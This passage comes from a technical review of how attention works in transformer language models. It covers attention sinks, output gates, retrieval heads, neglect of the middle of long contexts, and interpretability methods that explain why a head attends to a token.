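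Selection also makes attention more sensitive to unrelated text. In ordinary attention, an extra paragraph slightly lowers the weights of earlier tokens. With an indexer, the same paragraph can push a token out of the top 2,048 and remove it from every head in the layer. Patching one token may also change which other tokens the indexer selects. Researchers can prevent these changes by recording the selection and holding it fixed, much as Elhage and colleagues froze attention weights.

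An attention weight of zero is also ambiguous, because the token may be irrelevant to the head or the selection may have excluded it. A researcher could tell which by forcing the token into the selection and checking whether the head attends to it. This would be a useful check on retrieval heads, which depend on distant tokens. In V4.1-Flash, a token may be missing because of an indexer several layers earlier that made the shared selection or the candidate pool.

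Merged entries raise a different problem, since a 40% weight on an entry in V4 doesn't belong to any one token. Researchers can trace the entry back to its tokens by freezing the merging weights and the normalization step, which makes the entry a weighted sum of token vectors. But each token's share differs by coordinate. In the entry (3, 4), the 3 comes entirely from one token and the 4 from the other, so what a head copies depends on which coordinates its W_O reads.

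Some standard measurements would stop working. The usual induction score, for example, requires the attention weight on one particular earlier token. In V4, a token has its own entry only within the last 128 positions. A previous-token head still attends within that window, but a head that performs induction over longer distances has to match and copy from a merged entry, so the score would need to be redefined.

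Another approach makes part of the selection visible in the model's output. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to name the segments of a document it needs at each stage of its answer, and the software hides the others from its global attention layers. For Gemma-4-31B, this reduced the number of attended tokens by 45.8%, while accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.1%. The named segments are a more reliable record than a model's explanation of its own reasoning, because the software enforces the selection. A hidden segment may still have some influence, since the model can always read its answer so far, which may contain information from segments it read earlier.

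## Behaviours explained by attention and position

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, 78% of heads give at least 80% of their attention to the first token, usually a marker that carries no content. The share is 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 46% in the 8-billion one. Researchers have tested explanations of these attention sinks by changing how models are built. They have also switched off heads that seem to find facts in long texts. They have done far less of this kind of testing on the tendency of models to overlook the middle of a text.

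### Why heads need a sink

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens all score zero, the head writes the average of their values into the residual stream, which is mostly noise. If the first token instead scores 9 and has a value close to zero, it takes most of the weight and adds almost nothing to the output.

| Text | Weight on first token | Weight on a match scoring 12 | Weight on all other tokens |
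|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, no match | 89% | none | 11% |
| 1,000 tokens, one match | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens, no match, first token evicted | none | none | 100% |
| 100,000 tokens, no match | 7% | none | 93% |

One head in Gemma 7B outputs almost nothing unless an apostrophe precedes the current token. In Barbero and colleagues' example, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2026) proves that sinks are equivalent to a switch that sets a head's output to zero.

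The third row explains why sliding windows failed when engineers tried to generate very long texts. Quality collapsed once the first tokens dropped out of the cache, even though those tokens carried little meaning. In the example, evicting them makes the head write about nine times as much noise. StreamingLLM, a 2023 method, solved this by keeping the first few tokens in the cache along with the most recent ones. The term "attention sink" also comes from that work.

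### Why the first token serves

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that the causal mask makes the first token a natural anchor, because every query can attend to it and the rest of the text doesn't affect it.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models make this token easy to find. An early MLP adds very large values to a few coordinates of its residual stream, separate from the massive values in queries and keys. These coordinates dominate the vector, so after normalization it is nearly the same whatever the token was. The token's key is therefore almost constant, and a head can learn queries that match it. In the seven models they checked, at least 98% of vocabulary items produced these very large activations when placed first.

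Models can form attention sinks even without massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalization step at the end of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

The sink can also depend on a particular token instead of a position. Ruscio and colleagues moved the start marker to position 8 in Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, and a strong sink appeared there. Replacing the marker with a rare token almost removed the sink in Llama. Qwen 2.5 3B has no start marker, and its sink falls on whatever token comes first.

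Small training runs by Barbero and colleagues suggest that these differences come from the input the model was trained on. The table counts heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.3.

| Training texts | Test texts | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No start marker | No start marker | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Marker always first | Marker first | 90.8% | 2.69 |
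| Marker always first | Marker removed | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A model comes to depend on the marker if it was always present in training, but a model trained without it uses an ordinary token instead and predicts text about as well.

### A brake on mixing or an artefact of softmax

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much attention mixes information between tokens. After many layers of mixing, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart, and a head that attends to a sink mixes very little. They derive a bound on how much a change to one token's initial vector can affect another token's final vector. The bound is calculated by multiplying the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then adding up the results. Attending to a sink leaves less weight for those paths.

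They predicted from the bound that larger models and models trained on longer texts would have more sinks. The Llama figures fit this prediction, though models of different sizes may differ in other ways. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but at different context lengths. Sinks hardly appeared at 128 tokens and were common at longer lengths, while the losses were similar.

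To test this directly, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. This would fit the idea that the marker limits the spread, but removing it may simply have broken the model. In the table above, the same removal nearly tripled the loss of a model trained with the marker always present.

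The rival account is that sinks are a side effect of softmax. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which weighs each token separately and doesn't make the weights add up to one. No sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. This confirms a prediction of the softmax account but doesn't refute the other one, since a sigmoid head can stop mixing by giving every token a low weight. Both accounts could be true, because models might benefit from heads that stop mixing, and a softmax head would need a sink to do so.

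A training experiment by Sun and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the mixing account. They trained 7-billion-parameter models but calculated the loss only over certain positions in each text.

| Positions that counted toward the loss | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

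If long texts make sinks necessary, the last two models should have had many of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. They also found little difference between maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096, whereas Barbero and colleagues found a strong effect of length. Barbero and colleagues' models were far smaller and were trained on a twentieth as many tokens, and their sharpest contrast was with a length of 128, which Sun and colleagues didn't test. The new result is also harder to interpret because the largest activation in the 1,024-to-4,096 model grew tenfold, so the change in training did more than remove sinks.

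Some sinks carry information to other tokens instead of switching a head off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a two-layer model on a task that required sending the same information to every token. The sink's value vector had an ordinary length because it contained information the other tokens needed. A first token can't broadcast a summary of the text, but it can pass on its own identity. Ruscio and colleagues found that the first token's identity alone could predict 91% of the variance in the main direction of one head's output in Qwen 2.5 3B.

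### Learned sinks and output gates

If heads use sinks only to stay quiet, giving them another way to do so should make sinks disappear. One way is the learned number z in DeepSeek-V4's softmax, which takes a share of the weight but has no value. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists the same device in OpenAI's gpt-oss and in MiMo-V2-Flash. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that it amounts to ordinary softmax attention multiplied by a gate,

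g = σ(ln Σ_j exp(s_ij) − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

With z = 9, the gate is 0.11 when all 999 tokens score zero and 0.95 when one of them scores 12. These proportions match those in the example with a sink token, but no real token has to serve as the sink.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models with and without the learned term. At 350 million parameters, the term reduced attention on the first token from 11% to 0.7% and received 53% of all attention. The first token's value vector was about a third of the usual length without the term and normal with it. These results all match the predictions of the softmax account.

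The benefit to the model was small, so ordinary sinks apparently work almost as well. Loss fell by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, the three training runs gave gains of 0.0013, 0.0026 and 0.0271, which are too scattered to support an estimate.

Wang found that the learned term takes between 34% and 48% of attention in gpt-oss-20b. Yet *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found sinks on the start marker in the model's middle layers. The paper suggests that the model uses the marker's value as a fixed bias, which the learned term can't supply because it has no value. Adding a learned value to the term would test this.

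The other device is an output gate. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 before applying W_O. In their main version, the layer computes these numbers from the current token's stream. They tried several versions in a 15-billion-parameter model.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
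| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per coordinate | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, learned but the same for every token | 36.4% | 5.917 |

Sun and colleagues found the same contrast. Gates that depended on the current token reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to about 5%, while fixed gates left it above 41%. This makes sense, because whether a head has relevant tokens to attend to depends on the query, and a gate on the values is computed without access to later queries. The reduction in sinks doesn't fully explain the lower perplexity, since even the fixed gate lowered it while leaving most of the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between W_V and W_O.

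They then tested whether sinks matter for long texts. They trained models with and without gates on 32,000-token texts and extended both to 128,000 tokens with YaRN. These are the scores on RULER.

| Test | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 128,000 tokens, after YaRN | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Removing sinks made almost no difference within the trained length, but after rescaling, the model with sinks did much worse than the one without. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks can't adjust when the rotations change. That is plausible for heads like the one Jonasson studied in Phi-1, which holds its sinks in place with a slow rotary pair that YaRN slows further. But Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether restoring the sinks after rescaling would recover performance.

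### Heads that retrieve facts from long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, asked which attention heads a model uses to find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence (for example, one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco) in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only this sentence could answer.

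They counted a head as copying a token when the model was writing that token and the head attended most to the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 trials per model, varying the length of the text and where the hidden sentence appeared in it, and called any head that scored above 0.1 a retrieval head.

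In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero. A version of Llama 2 7B trained for 80,000-token contexts had 12 heads that copied something in every context tested. Other heads copied only certain words or only in certain texts.

The researchers then masked heads and tested the models on new hidden sentences. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. As more retrieval heads were masked, the model first left out details, such as the name of the park, and later made up an answer, such as that the best thing to do was to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. The text remained fluent, which is evidence against a general breakdown.

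The same effect appeared on a more realistic task, in which Mistral 7B answered questions about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in two settings, while masking random heads had no significant effect. The scores therefore predict the results of interventions on texts that weren't used to choose the heads, a test that most labels for attention heads haven't passed.

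Models seem to recall facts learned in training through a different mechanism. Masking the heads made little difference when Mistral answered exam questions directly, but when it reasoned step by step, masking lowered its accuracy and caused it to overlook information in the question. Wu and colleagues explain the first result by saying that direct answers come from knowledge stored in the MLPs. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the tests was GSM8K, where the numbers needed for the answer appear only in the prompt. Either other heads can retrieve those numbers, or the model's direct answers were already so poor that masking could hardly lower its accuracy further.

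When an unmasked model made up an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the attention sink, as heads do when they find no match. This alone doesn't explain why they found no match.

The same heads handle retrieval after context extension. Retrieval scores in Llama 2 7B and its 80,000-token version had a correlation above 0.8, and scores were similarly stable when developers turned a base model into a chat model. Training on longer texts seems to extend the range of existing heads instead of creating new ones. Across model families the correlation was below 0.1, but that comparison means little because head numbers are arbitrary, so head 5 in one model need not resemble head 5 in another.

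Later work supports the division of labor but not the figure of 5%. In the DuoAttention tests, a Llama 2 model needed ordinary attention in 25% of its heads. The score used by Wu and colleagues counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that this score can miss heads that find a passage by meaning so that the model can paraphrase it or reason about it. The paper also cites evidence that heads chosen by copying don't transfer well to other subject areas. The score probably also overlooks the concept-level heads that Feucht and colleagues found. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which aims to improve long-context models through their retrieval heads, still defines those heads by copying.

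### Neglect of the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models used a fact best when it was near the beginning or end of a long prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. Causal masking and position encoding could each contribute to this.

Causal masking gives early tokens more influence because more positions can attend to them and relay their information. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and everything before it, and ignore the residual connection. After one layer, every token in a 1,000-token text contributes 0.1% of the vector at the last position. After two layers, the first token contributes 0.75%, the 500th contributes 0.07% and the last contributes only 0.0001%. Adding more layers further increases the share from the earliest tokens.

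Rotary encoding can favor tokens near the end of the context, since the attention score for a content match tends to fall with distance. Local heads and the residual connection, which preserves each token's own vector, also favor the end. Because another effect favors the start, tokens in the middle have less influence than those at either end.

This explanation can fit any result too easily. The two forces could produce a dip in the middle, a steady rise or a steady fall, depending on how strong each one is. Attention heads in real models can also learn to prefer distant tokens, so neither force is fixed.

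The one-layer models of Urrutia and colleagues, tested on very short texts, did worst in the middle when the rotation was too slow for the index task. A single layer can't pass early information along a chain of later tokens, so rotation can produce a dip without that mechanism. The causal mask's direct effect on softmax fades early in a text, so any influence it has deep in a long text probably comes from paths through several layers.

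Sun and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that sinks draw attention away from the middle. Output gates removed most of the attention going to sinks, but the RULER score at 32,000 tokens rose by only 0.27 points, which suggests that this is not a major cause.

A clean test would train matched models with and without rotation in their global layers and compare accuracy at each depth. Kimi K3 has no rotations, but its recurrent layers also favor recent tokens, so a dip in its accuracy wouldn't be conclusive either.

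It is unclear how much current models still neglect the middle of the context, because average scores don't show where errors fall. A high average does limit how large the problem can be on simple tasks. Kimi K3, for example, scored 97.0 on RULER in tests by Ni and colleagues. If the evidence were spread evenly through the context and every error fell in the middle third, accuracy there would still be about 91%. Accuracy in the middle could drop further on harder tasks, where average scores are lower.

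### When retrieval succeeds and the answer is still wrong

A model can also find the evidence and fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with unrelated essays. They separately asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. With MMLU problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 perfectly. Its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

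Perfect recitation is strong evidence that the model can access the text, but reciting is the literal copying that retrieval heads do. Solving the problem may depend on other heads that fail at that distance.

To rule out distraction, they replaced the essays with spaces and then masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and question. The table shows accuracy with no gap and with a masked gap of 30,000 tokens.

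| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama 3.1 8B, masked gap | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral 7B, masked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The visible tokens are the same in both conditions, so softmax divides attention among the same number of them. The conditions differ in how far RoPE rotates the question relative to the evidence. This points to position encoding as the cause of the harm, and semantic reversal is one way it could happen. However, the empty gap is also new to the model, because in training, tokens 30,000 positions apart always had thousands of visible tokens between them. Llama's programming score fell by 50 points with the masked gap but only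 19.4 with spaces, which suggests that the masking caused some of the harm.

Rotation between evidence and question can't explain another of their results. When they put the spaces first and the evidence right before the question, the distance between evidence and question stayed constant, but accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. In these prompts, the start marker is far from the question, and thousands of extra tokens take a share of the attention. The last row of the sink example shows how this could reduce accuracy: a sink that takes 89% of the attention in a short text takes only 7% in one a hundred times as long. Trained heads may compensate by giving the sink higher scores, and nobody has tested this explanation on these prompts. The effect of "length alone" therefore probably involves at least two mechanisms.

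Larger models of the same period were less affected. With 30,000 spaces in the gap, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, and it made no errors in adding numbers. Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to current models.

Du and colleagues tested a remedy based on their finding. If length lowers accuracy, a model should do better when it first recites the evidence and then solves the problem in a fresh, short prompt. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without filler, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so the extra step alone accounts for only a small part of the gain with filler. For GPT-4o on two RULER tasks, the improvement was at most 4 points. The remedy doesn't require knowing which mechanism fails, and for the same reason its success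 doesn't show which one does.

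## Explaining why a head attends to a token

Researchers identified retrieval heads by checking which tokens they attend to and what a model can no longer do without them. Neither test shows why a retrieval head attends to one token rather than its neighbors.

Attribution graphs have the same gap. *Circuit Tracing* introduced them in 2025 to trace how a model reaches its answer on a single prompt. The nodes are features, and each edge measures how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. To keep the edges linear, the method freezes the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested. The graph can therefore show that a name was copied from an earlier token, but not why a head attended to that token.

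In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that their biggest remaining question was why a head attends to a particular token. They had tried training matched pairs of query and key features to reproduce a head's attention. Nearly all of the fit came from about a thousand induction features, and adding more features didn't improve it.

### Expanding a score into pairs of features

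Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from features that a sparse autoencoder has already found. The stream at position i is then

x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) · v_a + bias + error,

where v_a is the direction of feature a and f_a(i) is how active it is there. The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Writing the key's stream the same way and multiplying out gives

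s_ij = Σ_ab f_a(i) · f_b(j) · g_ab + terms with a bias or an error, where g_ab = v_a^T W_Q^T W_K v_b / √d.

Each term is a QK attribution, the amount that one feature at the query and one at the key together add to the attention score. The terms sum exactly to the score, so researchers can sort them by size and examine the largest.

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes the second mention with "Sue". The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is the one they found.

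| Feature at second "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | Activations | g_ab | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token is "Mary" | Follows "Mary" | 2 × 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Token is "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Follows "Mary" | 1 × 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The score is 5.2. Two matches contribute nearly all of it, and they work independently, since the mixed pairs add little.

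A large contribution to the score need not have a large effect on attention. Suppose the first "Mary" also has the aunt-or-uncle feature at strength 2, which gives it a score of 2.4, and a third token scores zero. "Sue" then gets 93.8% of the attention. Deleting the match between the two aunt-or-uncle features lowers the scores of both "Sue" and "Mary" by 2.0, so "Sue" still gets 90.8%. Deleting the match between "Mary" and "follows Mary" instead reduces the share for "Sue" to 42.9%.

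Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores, while the attention pattern depends on how those scores compete in softmax. They can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every competing token, but they have to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

### Which heads carry an edge

Many heads may attend to the same token, so researchers also need to know which of them matter for a given edge in the graph. Kamath and colleagues compute a head loading for each one. If a source feature s at position j feeds a target feature t at position i in the next layer, head u contributes

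a^u_ij · f_s(j) · f_t(i) · v_t^T W_O^u W_V^u v_s.

The loading is large only if the head attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. When "bark" attends to itself in the toy example, the loading for its verb feature is zero.

This works because every edge joins adjacent layers. In the original graphs, an edge could span many layers, and its effect could pass through any sequence of heads. If each layer offers 16 heads or a bypass, an edge with five layers in between has 17^5, or about 1.4 million, possible sequences. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer. However, influences through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only close to the prompt that produced it.

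### Prompts tested in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The old attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" straight to the output, which explains almost nothing. The QK attributions show that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads. They removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from what these heads use to compute attention scores, but left the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Since the heads could still have copied the name, the result is good evidence that the feature guides where they attend.

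They had to change so many heads because other heads in later layers started attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect.

The earlier half of the induction circuit was less expected, because its heads match on content although they do the job of previous-token heads. The heads that bring "Aunt" to the first "Sally" token match a first name at the query with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. Kamath and colleagues ignored position in this analysis and left its role open. If a text contains several titles, a content match alone can't determine which one belongs to "Sally".

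A second prompt is a French request for the opposite of "petit" (small), and Haiku outputs "grand" (large). A small set of heads mediates the step from "small" to "large". Suppressing features for "opposite" at the query made the model predict "petit" itself or words of similar meaning, such as "faible". Suppressing features for "adjective" at the key had a similar but weaker effect.

The third is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that retrieve the letter attend to option tokens that carry a "correct answer" feature. They tend to do this somewhat in any text, because part of the match comes from the query's constant bias, and more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. When the researchers suppressed the feature on option B and added it to A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. They could not fully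 trace how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error terms hide the relevant inputs.

Freezing attention hides the most in a fourth case, in which Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly generic features on "banana" contribute to the answer, so the features alone don't show why the answers differ. The difference comes from the heads that attend to "banana", with one set attending when the stated color fits and another when it doesn't.

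When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers didn't find clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the stated one.

These interventions are much stronger evidence than attention maps. But each concerns one prompt or a few similar ones, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect their labels for heads to hold on other kinds of text.

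### The expansion under RoPE and MLA

The formula for g_ab is for plain attention. Kamath and colleagues note that RoPE makes the linear map depend on position and that the method can be extended, but they don't work out the extension. It follows from the distance-dependent QK matrix G(m):

g_ab(m) = v_a^T G(m) v_b / √d = Σ_n [A_n · cos(m·ω_n) + B_n · sin(m·ω_n)],

where A_n and B_n are fixed numbers for the two features. Each pair of features now has one contribution per distance.

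The same two features can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. In the invented example, suppose the match between the aunt-or-uncle features uses a rotary pair that turns by 1 radian per token and is aligned at distance zero. Counting words and punctuation marks as tokens, the second "Mary" comes nine tokens after "Sue", so the match contributes 2·cos 9 = −1.82 instead of 2.0. With three more words in between, the contribution is 2·cos 12 = +1.69. If the match between "Mary" and "follows Mary" uses a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token, it contributes about 3.0 with or without the extra words.

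RoPE also changes the role of the bias. In plain attention, ignoring normalization, a term with the bias on the key side adds the same amount to every token's score, so softmax cancels it. With RoPE, that amount depends on distance and no longer cancels. The previous-token head constructed earlier gives every token the same query and the same key before rotation, so its preference for the previous token comes entirely from the interaction between the query-side and key-side biases. A researcher who sorted only the named features would not find why this head attends to the previous token, so the bias terms need to be plotted separately against distance.

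For MLA, the expansion splits in two. Leaving out normalization and query compression as before, the contribution of features a and b in head u is

f_a(i) · f_b(j) · [v_a^T (W_Q^u)^T W_UK^u W_D v_b + v_a^T (W_QR^u)^T R(−m) W_KR v_b] / √(128 + 64).

Only the second part, which passes through the rotary key, changes with distance, as in the head's full QK circuit. Matrix absorption only reorders the multiplications, so it doesn't affect either part. In Kimi K3, which doesn't rotate the separate key, neither part changes with distance.

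The split would let a researcher suppress the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" in the rotary key only, then in the latent vector only, and compare the effects on attention. This would directly test whether the rotary key carries content as well as position. These expansions are algebra, and they don't show which terms matter in a trained model.

### The same head on other texts

A head that selects answers in a quiz may do something else in ordinary prose. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool for checking this. For any head, the tool shows where the head attends in examples from a large collection of text, groups similar queries and keys, and computes QK attributions for a chosen pair of tokens. It also computes attributions for the OV circuit.

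When Luger and colleagues looked up the answer-selection head from the World War II prompt, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. The head seems to work more broadly, finding content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. In a classification task, for example, it matches features for sentiment. Its key projection brings together features that are nearly unrelated in the residual stream but all mean something like "this is the relevant part". They think this is a single behavior but aren't fully convinced, because they have studied only a handful of examples.

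Another head clearly serves several functions. Earlier work found that it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Using HeadVis, researchers found that it also joins the pieces of long words and of years, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. Attributions for individual years suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, so their explanations of individual examples did not give a rule for the other years.

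One of their heads attends to things that don't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's query and key matrices produce this by reversing the similarity between a country and its own cities. The average cosine similarity is 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 between the country's query and the cities' keys.

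This was hard to see in real text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, 87% of the attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to the word "a". Using QK attributions, the researchers found a Zambia feature on that "a", which an earlier head had put there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 8%. With 51 other African countries, the median was 27%. So the head's preference depends on whether the country fits, but something else also contributed, because attention fell sharply for most of the other countries too.

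Luger and colleagues tested these ideas mainly by changing the text and observing how the head's attention changed. This shows what the head responds to, but not how much its response affects the model's output.

### Explaining the competition in softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of competing scores. Its method, ACC++, explains an attention weight after softmax in four steps.

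1. It takes a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, such as heads and MLPs.
3. It uses a singular value decomposition to factor the head's QK matrix into matched query and key directions. Each component's output along one direction is a candidate cause.
4. It estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight, then removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold.

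The explanation consists of the candidates the method had to remove. It then repeats the process on the earlier heads among those candidates, producing a graph for the prompt. In the "Mary Sue" example, the match between aunt-or-uncle features would get little importance in an explanation based on weights, because the match raises the scores of two competing tokens equally.

The graphs are much smaller than those of the method's predecessor, which ignored softmax. For sentences with two names in which Gemma 2 2B has to identify who received an object, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Removing the selected signals also often changed the model's performance on this task. But the method guarantees only that the signals matter for attention, and it doesn't trace what led an MLP to produce a signal.

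Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe what each signal represents, then tested whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. This test is easy to pass. The share of signals that passed was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

An attention map can't replace this kind of analysis because a head can do the same job for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, for example, one late head copies the recipient's name whether it comes before or after the other name. When the recipient's name comes second, the head responds to a signal that marks the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

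In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to turn such explanations into rules that cover all texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they looked for a key feature that raises it through the OV circuit and a query feature that attends to that key. One first-layer feature, described by the rule "If … then", is active at "then" when "If" appears earlier.

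Competition for attention produces a second kind of rule. Another feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears, which draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. People who look only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly would miss this, because none of them contain the word that suppresses it. Friedman and colleagues tested such rules in the first layer by adding the distracting word to the start of real texts one to four times. On average, the feature became weaker with each copy.

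It is unclear how common these exceptions are, because the paper says in different places that over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features have one. It also reports that about 100 simple rules describe most features well. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate the texts where a feature was most active from texts where it was completely inactive. The rules did worse in later layers. They also assume that a head copies the content of the same feature it matches on, which is false for a head that finds a token by position and copies its meaning.

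### Splitting heads into smaller parts

A head that performs three unrelated functions is hard to explain as a single unit. One function may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they trained features to imitate an attention layer. When each feature was restricted to a single head, two to four times as many features usually had to be active at once to match the accuracy of features that could combine heads.

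In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the whole attention layer with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which imitates the layer's output using thousands of small heads. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 of these heads replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. Each small head's output is a single number times a fixed direction, so researchers can split that number exactly into contributions from earlier tokens.

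For the prompt "36+62=", three small heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more heads do the same for 62.

He and colleagues used a language model to rate how well people could understand Lorsa heads and ordinary sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa won 6 of 24 comparisons, lost 3 and tied 15. They also report that about a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to work spread over several original heads. Luger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behavior that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are combined. One Lorsa head that repeats "you" is split between two original heads, but both do induction on their own, so it wouldn't meet that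 standard.

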